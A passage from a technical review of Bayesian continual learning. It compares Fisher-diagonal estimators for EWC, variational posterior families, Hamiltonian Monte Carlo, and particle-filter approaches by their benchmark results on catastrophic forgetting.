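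They also found that separate penalties gave higher accuracy on all five permuted MNIST tasks, with a tiny network and untuned settings, when training lasted only 500 or 1,000 steps per task. With 10,000 steps, separate penalties made it harder to retain the most recent tasks. This fits the derivation, which assumes that training on task B reaches the minimum of the penalized loss. If training stops early, the latest weights are not yet a good compromise between the tasks, and a single penalty discards the old anchor, which is a better record of task A. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) still defines EWC with separate penalties.

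### Computing the diagonal

Most implementations of EWC keep only the diagonal, but they compute it in different ways. Van de Ven compared five estimators on task-incremental benchmarks, with 30 runs each and the best $\lambda$ for each estimator. Let $g_i(x,y)$ be the derivative of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ with respect to weight $i$ at the end of the old task.

| Estimator | Quantity averaged over the old data | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time, Split CIFAR-10 |
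|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,g_i(x,y)^2$ | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | The same, on a random subset | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled label | $g_i(x,\hat y)^2$ with $\hat y$ drawn from $p(y\mid x)$ | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | $g_i(x,y)^2$ with the true label | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched empirical | $\big(\sum_{\text{batch}} g_i(x,y)\big)^2$ for batches of 128 | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 s |
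| No penalty | – | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 s |

The choice of label can affect the Fisher estimate even when a network classifies every training image correctly, because the network often gives the correct label slightly less than full probability. This weakens the usual case for the empirical Fisher, which is that the choice shouldn't matter because a well-trained network's predictions match the labels. In the earlier two-class example, the wrong label contributes 99% of the exact value, but the empirical Fisher never uses it. Sampling uses it for only about one in a hundred such images, which makes the estimate noisy.

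The batched version squares a batch's combined gradient instead of each example's gradient, probably because PyTorch makes individual gradients inconvenient to obtain. Two widely used continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, do this, and van de Ven thinks it is the most common variant in the field. Combining the gradients before squaring lets positive and negative ones partly cancel. If the gradients in a batch of 128 are uncorrelated and average zero, the square of their mean is about 1/128 of the mean of their squares. This would help explain why the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one.

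Once $\lambda$ was adjusted to compensate for such differences, the estimators performed similarly. On Split CIFAR-10, the two exact versions scored on average 1.3 points higher than the other three, which is about two standard errors if the runs were independent. Van de Ven recommends using the exact formula on a subset of the data when computing time is limited.

An even cheaper estimate needs no computation after training. The Adam optimiser keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for each weight,

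$$v^{(t)}=\beta_2\,v^{(t-1)}+(1-\beta_2)\,\big(\bar g^{(t)}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar g^{(t)}$ is the mean gradient of the batch at step $t$ and $\beta_2$ is usually 0.999. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, used $v$ in place of the Fisher diagonal and called it the "Squisher". It has the batched version's cancellation, and it also mixes in gradients from roughly the last thousand steps, when the weights were different. Over five runs on task-incremental benchmarks, the final accuracies were:

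| Penalty weights | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 99.59% | 94.55% | 75.96% |
| Squisher, rescaled | 98.59% | 94.47% | 75.30% |
| Squisher, not rescaled | 98.85% | 92.05% | 61.53% |

Li, Dangel and colleagues write that the Squisher is slightly better than the Fisher in EWC, but in these figures it is slightly worse on all three benchmarks. On Split CIFAR-100, replacing the estimator lowered the score by 0.7 points, and leaving its scale uncorrected lowered it by another 14. They suggest starting the search for $\lambda$ at the Fisher's best value times the number of examples used to compute the Fisher. They describe their baseline both as training without a penalty and as using a uniform penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much varying the penalty across weights contributes.

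### Why other importance measures resemble the Fisher

On a simple quadratic loss, synaptic intelligence matches the diagonal Laplace penalty if training takes small, noiseless steps. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) found that in real training, synaptic intelligence's link to curvature comes from noise.

At each step, synaptic intelligence multiplies a weight's change by its gradient, with both computed from the same batch. Write the batch gradient as $g+\sigma$, where $g$ is the gradient on the full dataset and $\sigma$ is noise. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the weight's true contribution is $g(g+\sigma)$, but the algorithm records $(g+\sigma)^2$. On average, the excess equals the variance of the noise. In a test on permuted MNIST, this bias was five to six times as large as the quantity the method was supposed to measure.

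Under Adam, which divides each step by $\sqrt v$, the recorded term is roughly proportional to $(g+\sigma)^2/\sqrt v$. Since $v$ averages squared gradients like the numerator, the sum over training behaves like $v/\sqrt v=\sqrt v$. Synaptic intelligence therefore approximates the square root of the statistic that the Squisher uses. On permuted MNIST, the correlation between synaptic intelligence's importances and $\sqrt v$ was almost 1. The correlation fell on later tasks of a CIFAR sequence, where a strong penalty influenced Adam's steps, and returned to nearly 1 when Benzing weakened or removed the penalty.

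Memory aware synapses (Aljundi et al., 2018) measures how sensitive the squared length of the output probability vector is to each weight. In a confident network, one label dominates that vector, and the measure becomes roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient. If the gradients follow a normal distribution centred near zero, their average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the square root of their average square, so the measure is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher. The measured correlation between the two was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on CIFAR.

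| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Split CIFAR, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Its noise bias alone | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| The same without the bias | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Memory aware synapses | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The bias alone works as well as the full method, and removing it lowers accuracy. This is strong evidence that the original explanation was wrong. Benzing also predicted that larger batches, which contain less noise, would hurt synaptic intelligence. With batches of 2,048 images, the method's accuracy on the CIFAR sequence fell to 70.0%, while a version that estimates the square root of the Fisher directly reached 74.4%.

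This brings synaptic intelligence closer to the Bayesian account, but it also makes the method's success weaker evidence about posterior accuracy. No derivation justifies the square root as a precision in this setting. If one weight's Fisher entry is 10,000 times another's, EWC protects it 10,000 times as strongly, but the square root only 100 times. The two can't both be close to the right posterior, yet their accuracies differ by less than half a point.

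### Scale errors and missing correlations

The diagonal estimators differ partly by a constant factor, which tuning $\lambda$ removes exactly because the penalty depends only on the product of $\lambda$ and the estimate. The square-root result suggests that large errors in the relative penalties on different weights also do little harm on these benchmarks. Neither point extends to the correlations that diagonal estimates omit, because rescaling a zero off-diagonal entry leaves it at zero. This fits the sweep by Ritter and colleagues, in which no $\lambda$ gave the diagonal version a good result on both the first and the newest task.

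The benchmarks also differ in how accurate the posterior needs to be. Nearly all the tests of diagonal estimators used ten tasks or fewer, and most gave the network the task label. Kronecker factors showed their large benefit on a sequence of 50 tasks in a network with little spare capacity, where unnecessary restrictions from every earlier task add up. On the five image datasets, their benefit was 2.4 to 2.8 points, not much more than the 1.3-point difference between exact and cruder diagonals on Split CIFAR-10. None of these studies compared the diagonal estimators on the 50-task sequence, so a poor diagonal might hurt performance more there.

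For some models, storing a few correlated directions may use memory better than storing a complete diagonal. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* replaces EWC's diagonal with a rank-one matrix and reports better results on diffusion models. This would agree with the regression theory if most of the curvature lies along a single direction.

In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) computed the full Fisher matrix, which was feasible because their network had only two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained it on two Split MNIST tasks and timed the runs so that every method reached 90% on the second task after the same number of steps. The diagonal's overlap with the full matrix was about 0.09, where 1 means that the two matrices are proportional. The first task's loss also rose less with the full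 matrix than with the diagonal.

But when both tasks shared one output layer and the network had to choose among all the classes, every penalty failed, including the one with the full matrix. De Haan and colleagues argue that no penalty on the weights can succeed in that setting, because each new example interferes with the old classes differently while the penalty's gradient is the same for all examples. If that were right, the exact negative log posterior would fail too, since it is also a function of the weights alone. But adding it to the new loss reproduces joint training, which handles the same setting well.

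The quadratic shape of the approximation is a more likely cause. After the first task, the network gives the unseen digits a probability near zero, so the curvature is tiny in the directions that raise their scores, even though raising them far enough would ruin the first task. A very large $\lambda$ can partly compensate, which may be why Ritter and colleagues needed such strong penalties on disjoint MNIST. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the stored matrix becomes inaccurate as the weights move. Recomputing it between tasks would not prevent that, because the damage occurs during training on the second task.

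## Experiments that change the approximate posterior in variational methods

Variational continual learning fits its means and variances in a single optimisation, so an experimenter can't keep the trained weights and change only the curvature estimate, which is possible with a Laplace method. Researchers have instead varied how close training gets to the best mean-field Gaussian, or which family of distributions it searches.

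### Fitting the same Gaussian better

Swaroop, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning*, kept VCL's objective and its mean-field Gaussian and changed only the training. On Permuted MNIST they made 800 passes through each task's data instead of 100, because progress that seemed to have stalled was in fact just very slow. They restarted every task from small random means and small variances, of order 0.1 and 0.001, with the old posterior still serving as the prior. They also used the local reparameterisation trick. If a layer's weights are independent Gaussians and its inputs are $a_i$, the pre-activation of unit $j$ is Gaussian too:

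$$h_j\sim N\Big(\sum_i a_i\,\mu_{ij},\;\sum_i a_i^2\,\sigma_{ij}^2\Big).$$

The algorithm can then draw $h_j$ separately for each image, instead of drawing one set of weights for the whole batch. This makes the gradients less noisy and leaves the objective unchanged.

Accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.5% on multi-head Split MNIST and from 90% to 93% on Permuted MNIST, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 1 point. The network stayed the same for Permuted MNIST, but for Split MNIST it changed from two hidden layers of 256 units to one of 200, which may account for some of the difference. The study doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, but all of them are meant to improve optimisation, so part of the original forgetting must have come from optimisation error.

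Joint training of the same network with the same inference scheme reached 97%, so a mean-field Gaussian that handles all ten tasks well exists. The four points lost in sequential training therefore come from projecting the posterior after each task, plus any remaining optimisation error. Adding 200 stored images per task recovered 1.6 of those points. Widening the first hidden layer to 250 units, without stored images, gave 95.5%.

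*Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, 2019) used the same Permuted MNIST setup with a different optimiser, VOGN. VOGN follows the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than by how far it moves the means and variances. Over 20 runs, VOGN with 100 passes per task did at least as well as VCL with 800. Each pass takes longer with VOGN, two to five times as long as with Adam on the paper's larger image tasks. If two quite different optimisers reach similar accuracy, unfinished training probably isn't the main cause of the remaining gap.

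The earlier *Facilitating Bayesian Continual Learning by Natural Gradients and Stein Gradients* (Chen, Diethe and Lawrence, 2018) reports more mixed results from combining natural gradients with Adam. For the mean of a Gaussian weight, the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient times the variance, $\sigma_i^2\,g_i$, which slows changes to weights that the old tasks determined precisely. Adam's own scaling cancels any constant factor, so the rescaling matters only while the variances are changing. Over five runs with two layers of 100 units, the combination improved accuracy on Permuted MNIST but made no significant difference on the multi-head split tasks. *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) lists Permuted MNIST scores of 90.5% for this variant, 88.8% for its own run of plain VCL, and 86.3% for VCL with Vadam, another natural-gradient optimiser.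 These scores come from different codebases, so their order isn't firm.

Using a natural gradient doesn't move the minima of the objective, so any gain has to come from which minimum training finds or where it stops. Taking smaller steps for low-variance weights would also protect old tasks directly, even if the Gaussian came no closer to the posterior. Chen, Diethe and Lawrence plotted how the weights' variances shrank and found that the shrinkage was spread more evenly over the network in later Permuted MNIST tasks. This suggests that new tasks used weights the old ones had left free, but the plots describe only the stored Gaussian, not its distance from the true posterior.

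### Why training switches units off

After five Split MNIST tasks, Swaroop and colleagues' network used about one of its 200 hidden units per task, and removing the others did not change its predictions. On Permuted MNIST, 11 of the 100 units in the second layer stayed active. For the unused units, the approximate posterior over the input weights was at or near the prior, and the posterior over the output weights was concentrated near zero.

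Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trace this pruning to the KL term, which penalises every weight for differing from its prior. As a rough example, take a unit with 784 input weights and two output weights, all with a standard normal prior. Narrowing the posterior of each input weight to a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.32 nats to the KL term, or 249 in total. Centring both output weights at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds only 8 in total. The input weights then have no effect on the predictions and can return to the prior, where their KL penalty is zero. Unless the unit improves the log-likelihood by more than about 240 nats, switching it off gives a better value of the objective.

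With little data, the exact posterior would instead stay uncertain about the output weights. The plausible values of a unit's input weights would then depend on its output weight, and a mean-field Gaussian can't represent that dependence. Setting the output weight to zero removes it. To rule out poor optimisation as the cause, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network with 50 hidden units and started training at the true weights. Many units still switched off, though fewer when there was more data. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves a limiting version, in which the KL term pulls every output weight toward zero as the number of hidden units grows.

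Pruning makes the Gaussian a worse description of the posterior, and Trippe and Turner call pruning a shortcoming. Swaroop and colleagues argue that it may help continual learning, because the unused units stay available for later tasks. The penalty does keep them available in a multi-head network with one hidden layer. The old heads' weights from an unused unit stay firmly at zero, so training on a new task can change the unit's input weights without disturbing old predictions. The penalty for changing those input weights is small because their variances are close to the prior's.

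The benefit of pruning probably depends on each task having a separate head. Where tasks share a unit's outgoing weights, a new task can only use a pruned unit by moving weights that the old posterior holds tightly at zero. If their standard deviation is 0.01, moving one of them to 0.5 adds 1,250 nats to the KL penalty, so pruning could stop new tasks from using those units. This may do little harm on Permuted MNIST, since the second layer can keep using its 11 units as long as the first layer learns to undo each shuffle. None of these studies compared forgetting with and without pruning, so whether pruning helps is still a matter of interpretation.

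Trippe and Turner also found that a more flexible approximate posterior can give worse predictions. On six small regression datasets, they compared Gaussians with fixed variances, with learned variances (mean-field), and with a full covariance matrix in each layer. Each family contains the one before. The full covariance gave the worst predictions on five datasets and roughly tied on the sixth. On one dataset, its average test log-likelihood was −2.26, against −1.00 for mean-field and −0.70 for fixed variances. The best fit in a richer family is always at least as good by the objective, but training may not find it, and the full-covariance version could not use the local reparameterisation trick. A solution that is better by the objective may also predict worse, as happens with pruning.

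### Storing correlations between weights

The largest gain from a richer family comes from *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2020). They derived updates for a diagonal Gaussian and for one whose covariance within each layer is a Kronecker product, like the curvature that Ritter and colleagues used.

On ten Permuted MNIST tasks with two layers of 100 units, the Kronecker version lost about 2 points of average accuracy by the end, and its final accuracy on the first task was almost as high as that of a network trained on that task alone. The diagonal version finished at about 88%. In a second experiment, with 200 units per layer and gradual transitions between tasks, the Kronecker version lost less than 1 point and the diagonal version finished at about 94%.

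At each step, the Kronecker version also averaged over 2,500 draws of the weights, while the diagonal version averaged over 10, so some of the gain could come from less Monte Carlo noise. Running the diagonal version with 2,500 draws would have separated this effect from that of the correlations. The result agrees with the Laplace experiments, which had no such difference in sampling, and this makes it more likely that the correlations themselves matter. The Kronecker version also stored at least 1.5 times as many numbers in every layer, and several times as many in the first, where the inputs far outnumber the units.

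Neither version can have come very close to the true posterior. The algorithm makes several passes through the data and updates the stored Gaussian after every batch, so that it doesn't need to know when tasks change. In the gradual version it makes the equivalent of 20 passes, so it multiplies each image's likelihood into the posterior about 20 times. The comparison shows that correlations reduce forgetting under this procedure, but it doesn't measure how accurate either posterior was.

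Other recent work on structured posteriors mostly aims to reduce storage. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes an $m\times n$ weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of rank $r$ and puts the distribution on the factors. This takes on the order of $r(m+n)$ numbers, or 8,000 for a 400 by 400 layer with $r=10$, where the mean alone would normally take 160,000. But the distribution gives zero probability to any matrix of higher rank. If a sequential learner uses it as the prior for the next task, no later data can make that probability positive, so every later task would also have to fit into rank $r$. Low-rank covariance methods avoid this restriction because they keep a full mean and allow every weight matrix, but they save less storage.

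The mean-field Gaussian is still used, for example in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025), which applies it to a posterior over a limited window of recent datasets. *Variational Auto-Regressive Gaussian Processes for Continual Learning* (2020) reports 97.2% on Permuted MNIST and 90.6% on Split MNIST, compared with 95.1% and 81.9% for the best VCL variants. However, it also replaces the neural network with a Gaussian process, so the gains could come from the model as easily as from the posterior.

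### Normalising flows

A normalising flow turns a simple distribution into a complicated one by passing its samples through a series of invertible functions. A flow over every weight would be too large, so *Can Expressive Posterior Approximations Improve Variational Continual Learning?* (Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2020) uses an existing design that applies the flow to one multiplier $z_i$ per input of a layer, then draws each weight from $N(z_i\mu_{ij},\sigma_{ij}^2)$. Weights that share a multiplier are correlated, and the resulting distribution need not be Gaussian.

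The experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 200 units, trained on ten Permuted MNIST tasks with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on all tasks seen so far, measured after each task and then averaged. It also gives remembrance, a score that is 100% if old tasks lose no accuracy.

| Passes per task | Accuracy, mean-field | Accuracy, flow | Remembrance, mean-field | Remembrance, flow |
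|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.9% | 73.9% | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| 50 | 79.7% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% | 66.3% |

The flow version did worse than the other version after short training and slightly better after long training. Both ran from the same code for the same number of passes, but the flow has extra parameters, which Auddy and colleagues suggest may need more training. After 100 passes, the flow version did better on the more recent tasks, but both versions forgot the oldest tasks to a similar degree.

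I would not expect a large effect from this design anyway.

 

For the next task's penalty, the formula uses a draw of the old multiplier $z_i^{\text{old}}$ and treats the old posterior as an independent Gaussian around it. If that draw is independent of the new weights, the average penalty on one weight is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\big(w_{ij}-z_i^{\text{old}}\mu_{ij}^{\text{old}}\big)^2}{2(\sigma_{ij}^{\text{old}})^2}\right]=\frac{\big(w_{ij}-\mathbb E[z_i^{\text{old}}]\,\mu_{ij}^{\text{old}}\big)^2}{2(\sigma_{ij}^{\text{old}})^2}+\text{constant}.$$

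This penalty is a separate quadratic for each weight, the same form as the mean-field penalty, so any correlations between weights that the flow learned on the old task are lost before the next task begins. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a more flexible stored posterior would reduce forgetting.

The drop in accuracy with longer training also seems surprising given the results of Swaroop and colleagues. Allowing for batch size, their 800 passes come to about 47,000 steps per task, and the 100 passes here come to 50,000, yet longer training improved accuracy only in their study. The networks and starting values differ, and Auddy and colleagues don't determine the cause. Matching the number of passes doesn't guarantee that two posteriors are equally well fitted.

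### Radial posteriors

Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, changed the family mainly to make it easier to train. In a layer with $D$ weights, nearly all the mass of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt D$ from the mean. With 40,000 weights and $\sigma=0.1$, a typical draw is 20 units away. Draws are then very different from one another, which makes the gradients noisy. The radial posterior draws a random direction and a separate distance:

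$$w=\mu+\sigma\odot\frac{\epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|}\,r,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,I),\quad r\sim N(0,1),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The typical distance no longer grows with $D$. The method stores the same two numbers per weight as mean-field and makes no attempt to learn correlations.

Farquhar and colleagues used continual learning to test posterior quality, reasoning that a better posterior should make a better prior. The benchmark was a multi-head version of Fashion-MNIST split into five tasks. The networks had four hidden layers of 200 units, and neither method stored examples. The same grid search over training time and batch size selected 60 passes per task for mean-field and 20 for radial. After all five tasks, the radial network was still accurate on the first, while the mean-field network was less accurate on older tasks. With a single head, the radial network kept some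 accuracy on the old tasks and stayed accurate on the newest, but the researchers say it doesn't solve that setting.

They infer from the reduced forgetting that the radial posterior is closer to the true one, so the result can't also serve as evidence that a more accurate posterior reduces forgetting. The methods also differed in training time, although each had the amount that suited it best.

There is also an error in the penalty. A later note in the paper acknowledges that the formula for a radial prior lacks a term. Let $\rho$ be the length of the vector $(w-\mu_{\text{old}})/\sigma_{\text{old}}$ for one layer. The negative log density of the radial distribution is

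$$\tfrac12\rho^2+(D-1)\log\rho+\text{constant},$$

but the experiment used only $\tfrac12\rho^2$, which is exactly the penalty from a mean-field Gaussian. In a layer with 40,000 weights, doubling $\rho$ should add about 28,000 units through the missing term. The old posterior thus entered the next task as if it were Gaussian, and the improvement more likely came from quieter gradients or shorter training than from the shape of the stored distribution.

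### Mixtures over network outputs

*Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (Zhuo, Hao and Kuruoğlu, 2025) compared a single Gaussian with a mixture of three, because a single Gaussian can't capture more than one peak of the posterior. The paper's main method applies the KL penalty to the network's outputs at chosen inputs instead of to its weights. The rows below are for versions that use the approximate posterior from one task as the prior for the next, as VCL does, and take the chosen inputs from 256 stored examples per task.

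| Layers trained | Benchmark | One Gaussian | Mixture of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Split MNIST, class-incremental | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Last layer only | Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 52.6% | 53.8% |
| Last layer only | Skin conditions, class-incremental | 39.3% | 49.3% |
| All, fully connected | Split MNIST, class-incremental | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| All, fully connected | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 80.9% | 79.4% |
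| All, convolutional | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 94.5% | 83.2% |

The mixture scored higher on five of six benchmarks when only the last layer was trained, on features from a fixed, pre-trained network. When the whole network was trained, the mixture scored lower in six of eight comparisons, the same in one and higher in one. This is the opposite of what the argument about peaks predicts. With fixed features, the last layer is a logistic regression, whose exact posterior under a Gaussian prior has a single peak, whereas the posterior over the whole network's weights probably has many.

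Every method trained for 20 passes per task, but the mixture has three times as many means and variances to fit. The results have no error bars. The KL divergence between two mixtures has no closed form, so Zhuo and colleagues used an upper bound that compares each component only with its own predecessor. This bound makes the objective looser, which could cancel the benefit of a richer approximating family.

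Other choices mattered far more than the number of components. In the fourth row of the table, replaying the stored examples instead of relying on the old posterior raised the single Gaussian's score from 41.1% to 92.3%. With fixed features on class-incremental Split MNIST, ordinary VCL scored 25.2% and its mixture version 27.7%, while EWC scored 73.4%. EWC is also a diagonal method, but its penalty strength was tuned.

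Zhuo and colleagues made one direct check on posterior accuracy. On two problems with two-dimensional inputs, they plotted each method's predictions beside those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run on the data from all tasks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a sampling method that doesn't assume a shape for the posterior. On the first problem, which classifies iris flowers, the mixtures came closest to it. On the second, an artificial one, the two output-based methods that replayed stored data came closest, one with a single Gaussian and the other with a mixture. The comparison was by eye and covered predictions, not weights, but none of the other continual-learning experiments here compared its posterior with a near-exact one.

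## Near-exact inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Kessler and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to learn the tasks in sequence. They had seen single-head VCL barely outperform plain training on Split MNIST, and they suspected its approximate posterior was the cause. If so, a much more accurate posterior should prevent the forgetting.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from a posterior by simulating a ball that rolls without friction over a landscape. The ball's position is the weight vector $\theta$, and the height of the landscape is the negative log posterior. At each step the algorithm gives the ball a random momentum $m$ and follows its path for a short time, using the gradient to work out how it speeds up and slows down. With a perfect simulation, the total energy

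$$H(\theta,m)=-\log p(\theta\mid D)+\tfrac12 m^\top m$$

would stay constant. The simulation has small errors, so the algorithm accepts the endpoint with probability $\min(1,e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}})$ and otherwise leaves the ball where it was. In the long run, the ball spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, whatever the shape of the posterior.

### Five toy tasks

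The data were points in a plane. Each of five tasks was to separate circles from squares, and the boundary between them extended further to the right with each task. The setting was domain-incremental, and the model was a two-layer network with 10 hidden units.

For the first task, the prior on each weight was a Gaussian with a variance of 0.1. Kessler and colleagues ran 20 chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps of each and kept the next 10,000. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

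The second task uses the first posterior as its prior, so to simulate the ball, the algorithm must know the height and slope of $-\log p(\theta\mid D_1)$ wherever the ball goes. Samples alone don't provide these. Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, describes this as a general limitation of Markov chain methods, which can sample from complicated distributions but don't provide the density at a chosen point. So Kessler and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, chose the number of components by the likelihood of held-out samples, and used the mixture as the prior for a new set of chains. They also tried a normalising flow, but its samples predicted the current task poorly and it made the sampler numerically unstable.

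Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached an accuracy of 1.0 when run on the pooled data from all five tasks, but when run on the tasks in sequence, it forgot the earlier ones and did little better than single-head VCL. Multi-head VCL clearly beat it, which fits the earlier evidence that separate heads account for much of VCL's retention. Results on a second toy dataset were similar.

### Accurate samples, inaccurate prior

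By Bayes' rule, exact sequential updating ends at the same posterior as inference on the pooled data. In the joint run, that posterior classified every test point correctly. An accurate posterior would therefore have prevented forgetting on these tasks, so the forgetting must have come from an error somewhere in the sequential procedure.

The samples were probably good, at least for the first task. The chains appeared to converge, and their effective sample sizes, the number of independent draws each correlated chain is worth, were similar to those in earlier work. But Sommer and Rügamer (2026) write in *Position* that nobody can guarantee convergence for networks with many weights on a realistic compute budget, and that diagnostics computed on the weights are uninformative because many weight settings give the same predictions. Each proposal may also have moved the weights very little. If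 the reported trajectory length of 20 counts simulation steps and the momentum has unit variance, as is usual, a proposal moves a weakly constrained weight by only about 0.02, compared with a prior standard deviation of 0.32.

The fitted mixture density is the more serious problem. From the second task on, the chains sample from the mixture times the new likelihood, so even a chain that converges will converge to the wrong distribution. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that this biases all later sampling, and they identify density estimation as the weak point because the mixture removes probability from regions of weight space that matter for the next task.

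They checked the mixture only where the old posterior has its mass. They found that it had several components, fitted held-out samples, and produced networks as accurate on the current task as the original samples. These checks don't cover other regions that may matter for the next task. Suppose a region holds one millionth of the first posterior's probability. Even 200,000 independent samples would most likely contain none from it, so nothing in the fitting ensures the right density there. Now suppose the second task has 200 points, and weights in that region explain each of them better by 0.1 units of log-likelihood on average. The total gain is 20 units, which outweighs the 13.8-unit penalty from the region's small prior probability. The region should then hold nearly all of the updated posterior, but the mixture's log-density there may be hundreds of units too low.

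In a toy experiment, one can test the mixture directly because the old data are still available. One could take samples from the joint posterior, compute the first task's true log posterior at each, and compare it with the mixture's log density. Up to a constant, the difference is the error function $e_1$ from the error recursion, measured in the region where the error matters. Kessler and colleagues don't report this comparison.

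The symmetries of neural networks make the fitting harder. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the predictions unchanged, so a layer of $M$ units gives a typical solution at least $M!$ equivalent copies (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*). For 10 units that is 3.6 million copies, or 3.7 billion if they are tanh units, because their signs can also be flipped. Losing whole copies does no harm, since one complete set of representatives gives the same predictions as the full posterior. But 20 chains can settle around 20 different copies, and the mixture then has to use components to fit duplicates.

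The experiment shows that passing a posterior on to the next task is difficult, even with a tiny network and an excellent sampler. It gives no evidence that forgetting would still occur if the posterior were passed on exactly.

### Storing a richer density

Zhu and Kuruoğlu (2024), in *On Sequential Maximum a Posteriori Inference for Continual Learning*, try to approximate the loss on earlier tasks accurately over a whole region of weight settings. After each task, they draw random weight settings from a ball around the current solution. At each setting, they add the previous approximation to the loss on the task just learned, then train a second neural network to predict this sum from the weights. Its output becomes the penalty for the next task. They compare this method with a quadratic penalty that uses the full Hessian, tuning the penalty strength for both. None of the methods stored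 examples, and all results in the table are class-incremental. For the image benchmarks, they trained only the last layer, on features from a fixed network.

| Penalty | Iris, softmax regression | Iris, one hidden layer | Split MNIST, last layer | Split CIFAR-10, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| EWC | 63.3% | 33.3% | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Full quadratic | 66.7% | 63.3% | 92.5% | 61.3% |
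| Fitted network | 93.3% | 63.3% | 77.5% | 40.3% |
| Joint training | 96.7% | 100.0% | 95.1% | 76.3% |

The first column is the best evidence here that a more accurate density reduces forgetting. Each Iris task contains a single species of flower, so the loss is nearly flat in directions that raise that species' score and steep in directions that lower it. The fitted network can follow this shape, whereas a quadratic has to rise equally on both sides of its minimum. The network came within 3.4 points of joint training and beat the full quadratic by 27 points. The test set has only 30 flowers, so each one changes the score by about 3 points, but the lead over the quadratic is too large to dismiss.

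The advantage disappears in larger models. The last layer for Split MNIST has 650 weights, and in 650 dimensions 99.9% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1.1% of its radius. Uniform sampling therefore gives the fitted network almost no information about weights close to the old solution. Zhu and Kuruoğlu also suggest that this kind of inefficiency is a likely cause. On Split MNIST, the full Hessian did much better and came within 3 points of joint training. In a network with one hidden layer of four units, neither method came close to joint training.

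Another option is to pass on the samples and skip the density. Boopathy, Muppidi and colleagues (2024), in *Permutation Invariant Learning with High-Dimensional Particle Filters*, keep a set of weight vectors, called particles, each with an importance $w$. For a new loss $L$, every particle takes an ordinary gradient step, and its importance changes to

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\big[L(\theta_{\text{old}})+L(\theta_{\text{new}})\big]\right).$$

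They bound the distance between the particles' distribution and the true posterior. If each update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing distance by at most $C$, then after $T$ updates from an exact start the distance is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{C^T-1}{C-1}.$$

For $C=1$ the limit is $T\varepsilon$, which is the linear growth that errors in a consistent direction produce. For $C>1$ the bound grows exponentially.

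A second theorem bounds the loss on any earlier task by $\beta M$ plus a term proportional to $\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. The theorem assumes that every update brings the loss it trains on to at most $\beta$ times its previous value. This assumption fits Bayesian updating poorly. If the old data have concentrated the posterior almost at a point, an exact update barely moves it, so $\beta$ must be close to 1 and the bound allows nearly the maximum loss.

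The algorithm also discards most of the information a Laplace method would keep. Its derivation places a Gaussian of fixed width around each particle and treats the new loss as linear. A linear loss has no curvature, so the Gaussians never narrow to restrict changes to the weights that old tasks depend on. Old tasks are protected only by the importances, which are higher for particles with a lower total loss so far. Boopathy and colleagues report better and less variable performance than standard baselines on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, though averaging the predictions of several networks could produce some of that gain by itself.

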